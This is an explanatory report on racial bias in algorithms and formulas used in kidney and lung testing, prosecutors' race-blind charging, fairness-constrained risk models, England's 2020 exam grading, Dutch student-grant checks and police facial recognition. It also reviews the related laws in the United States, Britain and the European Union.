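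By July 2024, 27 of the 109 had received a kidney. Obayemi and colleagues write that the corrections "undoubtedly saved the lives of Black patients", but they didn't compare transplants or deaths with those of similar patients who gained no time. Donated kidneys are also scarce, so moving one patient up the list moves someone else down. That may well be fair, since the old formula had put those patients in the wrong order, but it doesn't increase the number of transplants.

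The formula was only one cause of unequal access to transplants. In *Sociodemographic Disparities in Adults with Kidney Failure*, which combines earlier studies, Black patients had 60 percent lower odds than white patients of getting a kidney from a living donor. Those kidneys usually come from relatives or friends, so extra time on the waiting list does little to close that gap.

### Lung tests

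Doctors test lungs by measuring how much air a person can blow out and comparing it with the amount expected for someone of the same age, height and sex. Until recently the expected amount also depended on race and was typically 10 to 15 percent lower for Black people. Suppose a Black man blows out 3 liters. If the expected amount is 4 liters, he reaches 75 percent of it. If adjusting for race lowers the expected amount to 3.5 liters, he reaches 86 percent. A doctor who treats anything below 80 percent as abnormal would diagnose a problem only without the adjustment.

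In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended using the same lung-function equation for everybody, regardless of race. *Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Testing* (Diao et al., 2024) estimated that this could change whether 12.5 million Americans count as having impaired breathing. Annual disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for white veterans, whose lungs look healthier under the new equation.

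A worse result can also hurt the patient by disqualifying them from a physically demanding job such as firefighting, or by making a surgeon less willing to remove a lung tumor. Diao and colleagues found that the two kinds of equation predicted respiratory illness about equally well, so we can't choose between them on accuracy alone. Their figures are projections based on reclassified test results, and nobody yet knows how many of these gains and losses will occur.

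### When a race term helps

Including race in a model can sometimes correct for worse data on one group. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients, both white and Black, have a close relative who had colon cancer. The records show all 100 cases for white patients but only 50 for Black patients, perhaps because doctors never diagnosed some of the Black patients' relatives. Among patients with no recorded family history, about 5 percent of Black patients and no white patients have an affected relative. A model without race treats these patients alike and underestimates the Black patients' risk.

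In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) compared predictions of colon cancer risk with and without race, using records of 77,836 American adults. Family history predicted colon cancer better for white participants than for Black participants, and the model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race improved the predictions and put more Black participants in the high-risk group, which could get them more screening.

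The race term delayed care for Black patients in the kidney equation but would lead to earlier care in the cancer model, which is a good argument against automatically removing race from every medical formula. Better family histories would be preferable to either version of the cancer model, with or without race, because the race term applies the same correction even to Black patients whose records are complete.

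### Hiding race from prosecutors

Since January 2025, California has required prosecutors to make an initial charging decision without knowing the suspect's race. *Justice without Sight?* explains that a prosecutor who knows nothing about the case reads the police report with racial identifiers removed. A second review then uses the full file.

About half of California's 58 counties use a free program called bc2 to prepare the reports. It converts each report to text, and a language model then replaces names and racial descriptions with neutral labels such as "Victim 3". Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, report that prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. Five counties told the researchers that they weren't complying with the law. The law sets no penalty for noncompliance, according to Government Technology.

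Walia and colleagues, who built bc2, tested it on 1,067 police reports from 88 places around the country. A more advanced language model searched the results for anything bc2 had missed, and the researchers corrected for that model's mistakes using a sample checked by people. bc2 met the legal mandate on 96.7 percent of the reports, leaving no name, mention of race or description of skin color. The test is strict because one missed name in a long report counts as a failure. But the researchers had used the same reports to find and fix faults in an earlier version, so the failure rate on new reports could be higher.

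A report that meets the mandate can still reveal a lot about race, for instance through a street address. The program therefore also removes locations, hairstyles and eye color, although the law doesn't require it. To measure the effect, the researchers estimated how often a statistical model would correctly identify which of two reports from the same county was about a white person when the other was about a non-white person.

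| Information available | Correct |
|---|---|
| Full narrative | 82.1% |
| After the redaction California requires | 70.2% |
| After bc2's redaction | 62.7% |
| Only the alleged offense and other basic facts | 52.9% |

The result in the last row is close to chance and reflects information a prosecutor has to know anyway. California's rule leaves the model 17.3 percentage points above that level, and bc2 removes 7.5 of those points. The researchers report this as a 43.1 percent reduction in the remaining racial signal (calculated before rounding). The figure assumes that the program catches everything it is supposed to remove. It also measures what a model can infer, and an experienced local prosecutor might do better or worse.

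Some clues to race have to stay because a victim's exact words may matter to the case, even if they are in African American English. Walia and colleagues also warn that prosecutors in a county where most arrested people are Black may assume that every anonymous suspect is Black. Blinding could then make treatment more equal by making it harsher for everyone.

### Whether blinding changes decisions

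Nobody has yet shown that blinding changes whom prosecutors charge. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes the first pilot, in a large American county. Prosecutors carried out just over 400 blind reviews and eventually filed charges in 57 percent of those cases, compared with 52 percent of cases without a blind review. With blinding, the charging rate was 4 percentage points lower for Black suspects and 17 points higher for Hispanic suspects. After adjusting for the type of case and the prosecutor, the researchers found no significant effect overall and no significant difference between racial groups, but the estimates were imprecise. Prosecutors had also chosen some of the cases themselves, so the pilot wasn't a true randomized trial.

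The blind decision is provisional, which limits its effect. In the pilot, prosecutors reversed 144 of 416 blind decisions after reading the full file. The reversals don't show bias, because the file contains other new evidence as well as the suspect's race. Yolo County's district attorney said he had seen no evidence of prosecutors changing their minds once they learned a suspect's race, according to Route Fifty's *County DA pilots race-blind charging algorithm* (2021). This was his impression of his own program, and he released no results with it.

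Blinding can remove bias only where race affects decisions. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found little sign that race had affected charging in their county before the pilot. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) reports similar charging rates for comparable Black and white people in one jurisdiction, and describes earlier evidence as mixed. Blinding might do more in the federal courts, where Starr and Rehavi studied 36,659 people and concluded that prosecutors' initial charges were the main source of racial gaps in sentences.

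A much larger trial should give a better answer. *Blind Justice*, its public registration (Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko, 2023), describes a plan to randomly assign 49,000 cases at five sites to blind or ordinary review. The researchers expected about an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect if charging rates were 2.75 percentage points higher for Black and Hispanic people and blinding removed 90 percent of that gap. The trial could easily miss a smaller benefit. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had recently ended, but they gave no results.

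### Forcing a model's results to be more equal

The simplest way to balance a model's results is to set a different threshold for each group. A court that flags everyone with at least a 50 percent risk could instead flag Greens at 55 percent and Blues at 45 percent. The Greens' false positive rate would fall and the Blues' would rise. The court would have to know each person's group, which raises legal problems if the groups are races.

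Developers can also build the requirement into training. An ordinary model looks for the rule that makes the fewest errors. A constrained model looks for the best rule that also meets a condition such as this one:

|share of Greens flagged − share of Blues flagged| ≤ 0.02

Software can do this by fitting the model many times, giving some people's records more weight each time, and keeping the most accurate version that meets the condition. The developer needs to know which group each person belongs to during training, but the finished model may not need that information.

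Both methods can have a drawback. If a court can detain only a fixed number of people, it prevents the most recorded crime by detaining those with the highest predicted risk, whatever their group. With separate thresholds, it releases some Greens with a risk of 50 to 55 percent and detains Blues with a risk of 45 to 50 percent in their place. If these people are spread evenly across each range, about five more people are rearrested for every 100 swaps (52.5 instead of 47.5).

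In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) used COMPAS data from Broward County to estimate how much fairness constraints on detention would increase violent crime. They compared each constrained rule with the rule that prevented the most violent crime, keeping the number of detentions the same. Detaining equal shares of Black and white defendants increased violent crime by an estimated 9 percent, and equalizing false positive rates increased it by an estimated 7 percent. These estimates again count only crime that led to an arrest.

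### Is the cost real?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that such estimates measure accuracy against biased data. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, a fairness constraint that makes a model less accurate at predicting rearrest could still improve its predictions of crime.

The invented example shows that this is possible. If police miss one in ten Blues who reoffend, the Blues' true risk is 52.8 percent instead of 47.5 percent, and the swaps lead to no extra offenders. But if police miss one in ten Greens who reoffend instead, the Greens' true risk is 58.3 percent, and the number of extra offenders more than doubles, to about 11 per 100 swaps.

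The argument therefore depends on whose crimes the police miss, which varies with the type of crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite estimates that Black Americans make up 29 percent of drug arrests but 12.5 percent of illegal drug users. But for robbery and assault, Fogliato and colleagues found that police were less likely to make an arrest when the offender was Black. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's correction could therefore go in the wrong direction for violent crime, which they think courts should care about most. They accept that a constraint could overcorrect.

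They also tested constrained models on 1,244 people, using rearrest within two years as the outcome. They ran the test once for each constraint, with a separate standard model each time. The table is calculated from their counts. They define a "positive" prediction in two opposite ways, but the counts match known rearrest rates only if "positive" means low risk. "Flagged" here therefore means the model predicted high risk.

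| | Standard model, run 1 | Equal shares flagged | Standard model, run 2 | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people flagged (of 621) | 218 | 14 | 296 | 156 |
| Others flagged (of 623) | 82 | 9 | 135 | 63 |
| Flagged and rearrested (of 441) | 210 | 20 | 290 | 180 |
| Flagged but not rearrested (of 803) | 90 | 3 | 141 | 39 |
| Correct predictions | 74% | 66% | 77% | 76% |

The model with equal shares reaches equality by flagging almost nobody. It classifies 66 percent of people correctly, compared with 65 percent for a tool that never flagged anyone, so a court that had good reasons to release nearly everyone could do so about as accurately without the model.

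The model that aims for equal error rates is nearly as accurate as the standard one, but it flags only half as many people. As a result, it avoids 102 wrong flags and misses 110 more people who were rearrested. A court could make a similar trade by raising the threshold for everyone. The constraint also didn't equalize the errors measured by rearrest. Among people who were not rearrested, Black people were still nearly three times as likely as others to be flagged. A fair test would compare models that flag the same number of people, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues did.

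Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also claim that models like COMPAS amplify the bias in their data. In their records, Black people were about 2.1 times as likely as others to have a high COMPAS score, and in their model's predictions 2.7 times as likely. But they trained the model to predict COMPAS scores, so the result shows that an imitation of COMPAS exaggerated the racial gap in those scores, not that COMPAS exaggerated a gap in arrests. Yes-or-no predictions often exaggerate gaps. If 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of another have high scores, a model that uses only group membership will predict a high score for everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

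Neither side has measured how much a fairness constraint reduces accuracy in predicting crime, because neither has data on who actually committed crimes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues are right that a constraint can't improve on the best possible rule for predicting the recorded outcome. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai correctly object to putting accuracy on that outcome above everything else, but their evidence doesn't justify telling a court that the constraint loses no accuracy, especially in predicting violence.

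### Looking for equally accurate models with smaller gaps

Most models in use aren't the best possible, so it may be possible to reduce a racial gap without losing accuracy. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite work by Emily Black and colleagues, who argue that almost any prediction problem has several equally accurate models. Two models can each be right about 75 percent of people but wrong about different people, so one may have a much smaller racial gap. Black and colleagues think developers should have to search for such models, known as less discriminatory alternatives. Changing what a model is trained to predict can also help, as it did when researchers replaced medical spending with illness.

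In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) studied models for allocating limited help in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. Adjusting the selection for each group after training made the results substantially fairer with almost no loss of accuracy. Other attempts have worked less well, including those by Gándara and colleagues with models that predict college success.

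A developer who tries hundreds of models will find some that look fairer by chance. The developer then needs to test the chosen model on new records, with enough people in each group to tell a real improvement from a chance one.

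## Official inspections, press investigations and the law on testing

Inspectors, reporters and lawyers often start from a complaint, whereas audits and trials look for a pattern in a set of records. They obtain internal documents, interview the people affected and ask staff what they did, so they can learn things that outcome data don't contain, such as whether officials already knew about a fault. The Markup, for example, discovered that Wisconsin had measured the racial gap in its own dropout scores.

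Cases reach investigators because something went wrong, so this method can show how a failure happens but not how common it is. Even with a hundred cases, nobody has counted the decisions that went well or the victims who never found out they were harmed.

### England's exam grades in 2020

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. For A-levels, which decide university places, the exams regulator Ofqual asked teachers to predict each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject. The predictions would have raised the share of grades at A or above from about 25 percent to about 38 percent, so Ofqual mostly set them aside and used the rankings.

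An algorithm worked out how many of each grade a school would get in each subject. The share of students getting a particular grade was:

share = C + r(q − p)

- C is the share of the school's students who got that grade in the subject in earlier years, usually the previous three.
- q is the share that national patterns predicted for this year's students, given their results in earlier exams.
- p is the same prediction for the school's previous students.
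- r is the share of this year's students whose earlier results were on file.

Suppose 20 percent of a school's history students got an A in past years, and the predicted share of As is 25 percent for this year's students and 21 percent for the earlier ones. If r is 90 percent, the school's share of As this year is 20 + 0.9 × (25 − 21), or 23.6 percent. In a class of 30 that means seven As, which go to the top seven students in the teacher's ranking, and the eighth student gets a lower grade however good she is.

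The results of a few past students are a poor guide to how the next few will do, so Ofqual used the teacher's grades where a school had five or fewer students in a subject. For groups of up to about 15, it blended the teacher's grades with those based on past results.

When the results came out on August 13, the algorithm had lowered nearly 40 percent of the teachers' grades. Strong students at schools with weak records were most at risk of losing out. Private schools gained the most, probably because they have more small classes, where the algorithm kept the teachers' generous grades. Their share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 2 points at state comprehensives and 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges, which teach larger groups.

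Ofqual had checked for bias and found that the gaps between groups were much like those of earlier years. This was to be expected from a method designed to reproduce earlier results, and it didn't help a student whose grade depended on the results of earlier students at her school. Ofqual had also tested the algorithm on 2019 data. No teacher rankings existed for that year, so Ofqual ranked students by their actual exam marks, which made the test easier than the real task. Even so, the algorithm got about a third or more of the grades wrong in most subjects.

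On August 17, after days of protest, the government and Ofqual gave every student the higher of the two grades. Students in large classes gained the most, though some had already lost their university places. Nobody can tell which set of grades was more accurate, because the exams never took place.

### The Dutch student-grant checks

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, gives more to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 it used a risk profile to look for students who claimed the higher grant while living with their parents. The profile rated students as higher risk if they were younger, in vocational education or registered close to their parents' address. Staff then chose whom to investigate, often with a home visit. Students who failed the check had to repay money and could face a fine.

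The profile did not include ethnicity or origin. But Dutch students with a migration background are more likely to be in vocational education and more often live near their families, so type of education and distance from family could both act as proxies.

In June 2023 Dutch reporters published information from lawyers who had defended students against DUO. About 97 percent of nearly 400 cases involved a student with a migration background. This was alarming, but it didn't establish that the profile was biased, since students who go to a lawyer may differ from the others DUO accused.

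DUO stopped using the profile, and outside investigators took over the investigation. DUO had no record of students' origins, so the national statistics office linked DUO's files to the population register and supplied totals for each origin group. Students with a non-European background were heavily overrepresented among those with high risk scores and among those whose homes DUO visited.

The fraud that DUO had found was not evidence that the profile worked, because the cases found depended on whom inspectors had visited, much as recorded crime depends on where police patrol.

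The education minister apologized in March 2024. That November the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the selection had been discriminatory and illegal, because DUO couldn't justify its criteria. The government set aside €61 million to cancel fines and refund repayments for more than 10,000 students. It chose to reverse the decisions even though some of the students had probably broken the rules.

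### Wrongful arrests after a face match

In early 2026 British police handcuffed Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton on suspicion of a £3,000 burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited. *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, by Wilding and Booth, reports that software had matched his police photo to CCTV footage of the burglar. Choudhury offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton that day, but police held him for nearly 10 hours. He says the man in the footage looked about 10 years younger and had no beard, and that the officers who came to interview him could see he was the wrong man.

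Choudhury's lawyer, Gould (2026), writes in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that the photo was more than four years old. Police had it only because they had wrongly arrested Choudhury once before, after somebody attacked him on a night out.

Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". Its spokesperson told reporters that the arrest was lawful and based on the officers' own comparison of his face with the footage. Both statements could be true, but the officers' comparison adds little independent evidence. A search of 19 million photos picks out people who look like the suspect, so an officer who then compares the two faces will often see a resemblance even if the match is wrong. Checking where the person was on the day of the crime would add far more.

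Photo lineups have the same problem, because a witness may pick the lookalike that the software found. Ojo's *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes* summarizes 14 wrongful arrests in the United States that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) collected. In at least seven, police had put the person in a lineup because of a face match. The most recent case is that of Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma, who had never been to Maryland when police there got warrants to arrest her for bank fraud. A bank investigator had run security footage through face-matching software and passed on her name. She spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges, and she lost her job, according to ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*.

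Lawsuits can reveal how police handled evidence besides an algorithm's match. Nijeer Parks, a Black man in New Jersey, spent 10 days in jail after a false facial recognition match. According to ACLU-NJ, his lawsuit revealed that police had ignored other leads, including a sneaker the real suspect lost while running away.

A Washington Post investigation identified at least 15 police departments in 12 states that had arrested people after a facial recognition match, without independent evidence against them, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*. In most cases this broke the department's own rules. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) reports that most of the departments also failed to collect basic information such as alibis.

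### Why nobody knows how often it happens

The number of known wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States is uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine by March 2026, and the ACLU listed 14 in April. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* describes a fifteenth.

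All these counts depend on someone finding out that the police used the software. Most American departments don't have to report its use and few keep records, according to Washington Post text in the AI Incident Database. According to another entry in the database, police in Miami ran 2,500 searches between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions. Fewer than 7 percent of defendants learned that the technology had been used. An innocent person who took a plea deal without knowing about the match would not be counted.

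By November 2025, British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to police documents quoted by Wilding and Boffey. Choudhury's arrest followed within about three months. Around the same time, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom officers had held for 13 hours after a face match. Forces may have reported no wrongful arrests earlier mainly because they weren't looking for them.

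Most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested in the United States after a false facial recognition match are Black. Laboratory tests have found more false matches for some groups, which could be part of the reason. But the same pattern would appear if police searched more often for Black suspects, or if Black people were overrepresented in the databases. Robert Dillon, the fifteenth known case, is white. His case hardly weakens the evidence of bias, because false matches can be more common for some groups and still happen to others.

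### The inspectorate's report

When the Home Office disclosed the bias in Britain's police software in December 2025, it also asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales to look at how forces used the software. The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* stated that police were confident their training and procedures protected the public from the bias.

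According to Bot Mutiny, the inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators didn't know that a match is only a lead, not evidence, and that some made too few other inquiries before acting on a match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Staff also searched with photos that were blurred or showed several faces. Forces had kept custody photos they should have deleted, which puts more innocent people at risk of a false match.

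CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that police ran 291,341 of these searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74 percent returned at least one possible match. Somebody then had to decide whether a face was the right one in about 216,000 searches. The percentage is a poor measure of how useful the software is. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found evidence of a positive match or lead in only 81 of 4,006 searches, or 2 percent. The Scottish figure includes searches of a database of child abuse images, so the two aren't directly comparable, but most possible matches probably don't help an investigation.

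An inspection has an advantage over press reports because inspectors can look at cases in which nothing went wrong. But a "small number of cases" does not give an error rate. To calculate one, police would have to record every search, what officers did next and whether the match was correct. In audits reported in August 2026, the data protection regulator found that compliance was worse for searches of stored images than for live face recognition, and it also asked forces to keep clearer records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

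### Britain's planned law

British police already have some duty to test for bias. Public bodies must consider how their policies affect people of different races and sexes. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken this duty by not doing enough to find out whether its live face recognition software was biased. But the inspectors found no comprehensive law on face searches, which makes it harder for forces to know what safeguards they need.

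The government announced such a law a week before the inspectorate's report came out. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises a legal code of practice and independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force that breaks the rules from using the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) says the law will also cover other public bodies and similar technologies.

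A single regulator with real powers would improve on a system in which police knew about a bias for more than a year before telling the data protection regulator, but the plan for one is vague. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner supports the plan but asks what the tests of necessity and proportionality will be, which protections Parliament will write into the law itself, and whether the regulator will have enough money. The government had not put the bill before Parliament by mid-November.

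One promised rule would allow face recognition only where officers believe that wanted people could be present. This makes sense for live cameras but would not restrict searches of stored photos, such as the one that led to Choudhury's arrest. The Home Office describes the replacement software for these searches as proven to be "without bias", but a test on 401 volunteers can't support such a strong claim. Even unbiased software will sometimes find an innocent lookalike, so requiring other evidence before an arrest would probably protect more people than bias testing alone. Ojo wants the law to impose this requirement.

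### Discrimination without intent

Disparate impact is the American term for a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. Europeans call it indirect discrimination. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) explains in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* that intent doesn't matter. The person complaining has to show that the practice harms the group more than others. The organization can then defend the practice by showing that it is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. In the United States, the person complaining can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would work as well.

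The Dutch grant checks fit this definition closely. The criteria were neutral and the effect was unequal, and DUO couldn't justify the difference.

The doctrine suits algorithms because it doesn't require proof of motive, which algorithms don't have. It also lets organizations use a tool with unequal results if they have a good reason. But Zuiderveen Borgesius points out two weaknesses. First, a person whom a bank's website turns down can't see whether it also turns down a disproportionate number of women, so most victims never find out. Second, whether a justification is good enough depends on all the circumstances, so it's hard to know in advance what the law allows.

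### The retreat in Washington

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as the law allows and to make enforcing it a low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for the organizations it funds, which include many police forces and courts. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue under such rules, so enforcement depended on the government.

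The administration argues that the disparate impact doctrine treats unequal results as proof of wrongdoing and pushes organizations to consider race to avoid lawsuits. The second objection has some merit, since setting a different threshold for each race may be illegal. But without the doctrine, someone harmed by a biased score usually has to prove that an institution meant to discriminate. The health score that predicted spending disadvantaged Black patients, although nobody found that this was intended.

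Since May 2025, a rule under the Affordable Care Act has required hospitals and other healthcare organizations that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify patient care decision tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of these tools.

The rule covers simple formulas as well as AI, so it would cover a kidney equation that adjusts for race. It puts responsibility on the hospitals that use these tools, and hospitals are in the best position to see what happens to patients. But it doesn't require them to measure anything, and checking a tool's inputs would have missed the bias in the spending score, which didn't use race.

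### What the states require

Some states have kept or extended protections that the federal government has dropped. Illinois has allowed people to sue state and local governments for disparate impact since 2003. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules that cover automated decisions. California requires agencies that run pretrial risk tools to check the tools' accuracy every three years.

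Washington State requires face recognition vendors to let outsiders test their software for differences between groups. Maryland regulates what officers do with a match, which software tests cannot address. Police there may not rely on a match alone to establish probable cause for an arrest.

Colorado went further in 2024 with a law that would have required developers and users of AI in areas such as education and healthcare to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Businesses objected to the cost, and legislators postponed the law in 2025. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and he criticized Colorado's by name in the order.

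When states pass their own laws, other lawmakers can see which rules work before copying them. But a defendant's protection then depends on where the police arrest him, and a company that sells one tool nationwide may have to test it in several ways.

### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act requires testing before anyone has suffered harm, whereas a lawsuit comes afterwards. It classes many systems in education, policing, courts, public benefits and emergency healthcare as high-risk. Developers of these systems must check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to prevent them. Police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on a match from a search of stored images.

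These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed most of them to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, including many medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. Using only a person's profile or personality to predict that they will commit a crime has been banned since February 2025.

Supporters of the delay say companies can't comply until official technical standards exist. But the delay also means schools, police forces and hospitals can use untested systems for longer. Under the Act, most developers will assess their own products. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it might not cover a hand-built profile like DUO's or a formula like Ofqual's, although both did serious damage.

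Testing for racial bias usually requires data on race, which European privacy law generally forbids organizations to use. The Act lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias if alternatives such as synthetic data would not work. They must limit who can see the data, may not pass it on, and must delete it when they have finished. The European Commission's proposal for the amendment extended this permission to other AI systems. As critics of such exceptions point out, collecting the data creates a new risk of leaks or misuse, but without the data an organization usually can't tell whether it is discriminating by race.

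### When nobody recorded race

In the Dutch solution, a statistics office links the records and returns only totals for each group. This is probably the best method available, because the agency never learns any individual's origin. It requires a good population register, which many countries lack. An institution can also ask people directly, though those who answer may differ from those who don't.

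American auditors often estimate race from surnames and addresses. The probability that someone is Black is:

P(Black | surname, area) = P(Black | surname) × P(area | Black) / total

The total is the sum of this product across all racial groups. Suppose 40 percent of people with a certain surname are Black and the rest are white, and an area is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black people and 1 in every 100,000 white people. The products are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black people and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white people, so the probability that someone with that surname in that area is Black is 1.2/1.8, or 67 percent. The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. It tends to work better for Hispanic and Asian Americans than for Black Americans, who share many surnames with white Americans.

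An auditor who has only probabilities for each person's race can assign everyone to their most likely group, or can divide each person between groups, so that someone with a two-thirds chance of being Black and a one-third chance of being white counts as two-thirds of a Black person and one-third of a white person. Both methods can give the wrong answer, even if every probability is correct. In a hypothetical city, Eastside has 800 Black and 200 white residents, and Westside has 200 Black and 800 white residents. The auditor knows where people live but not their race. In one scenario, police flag 30 percent of Eastside residents and 10 percent of Westside residents, regardless of race. In the other, they flag 30 percent of Black residents and 10 percent of white residents, regardless of neighborhood.

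| Gap between Black and white residents in the share flagged | Police treat areas differently | Police treat races differently |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 12 points | 20 points |
| Everyone assigned to the likeliest group | 20 points | 12 points |
| Everyone counted in fractions | 12 points | 7.2 points |

Counting in fractions measures the gap exactly if officials treat neighbors of different races alike. If they don't, it misses almost two-thirds of the gap here, because it assumes that Black and white people in the same area are equally likely to be flagged. Assigning people to groups exaggerates the gap in the first case and understates it in the second. An auditor can't tell from the addresses alone which case is true, but asking even a small random sample of residents about their race would help.
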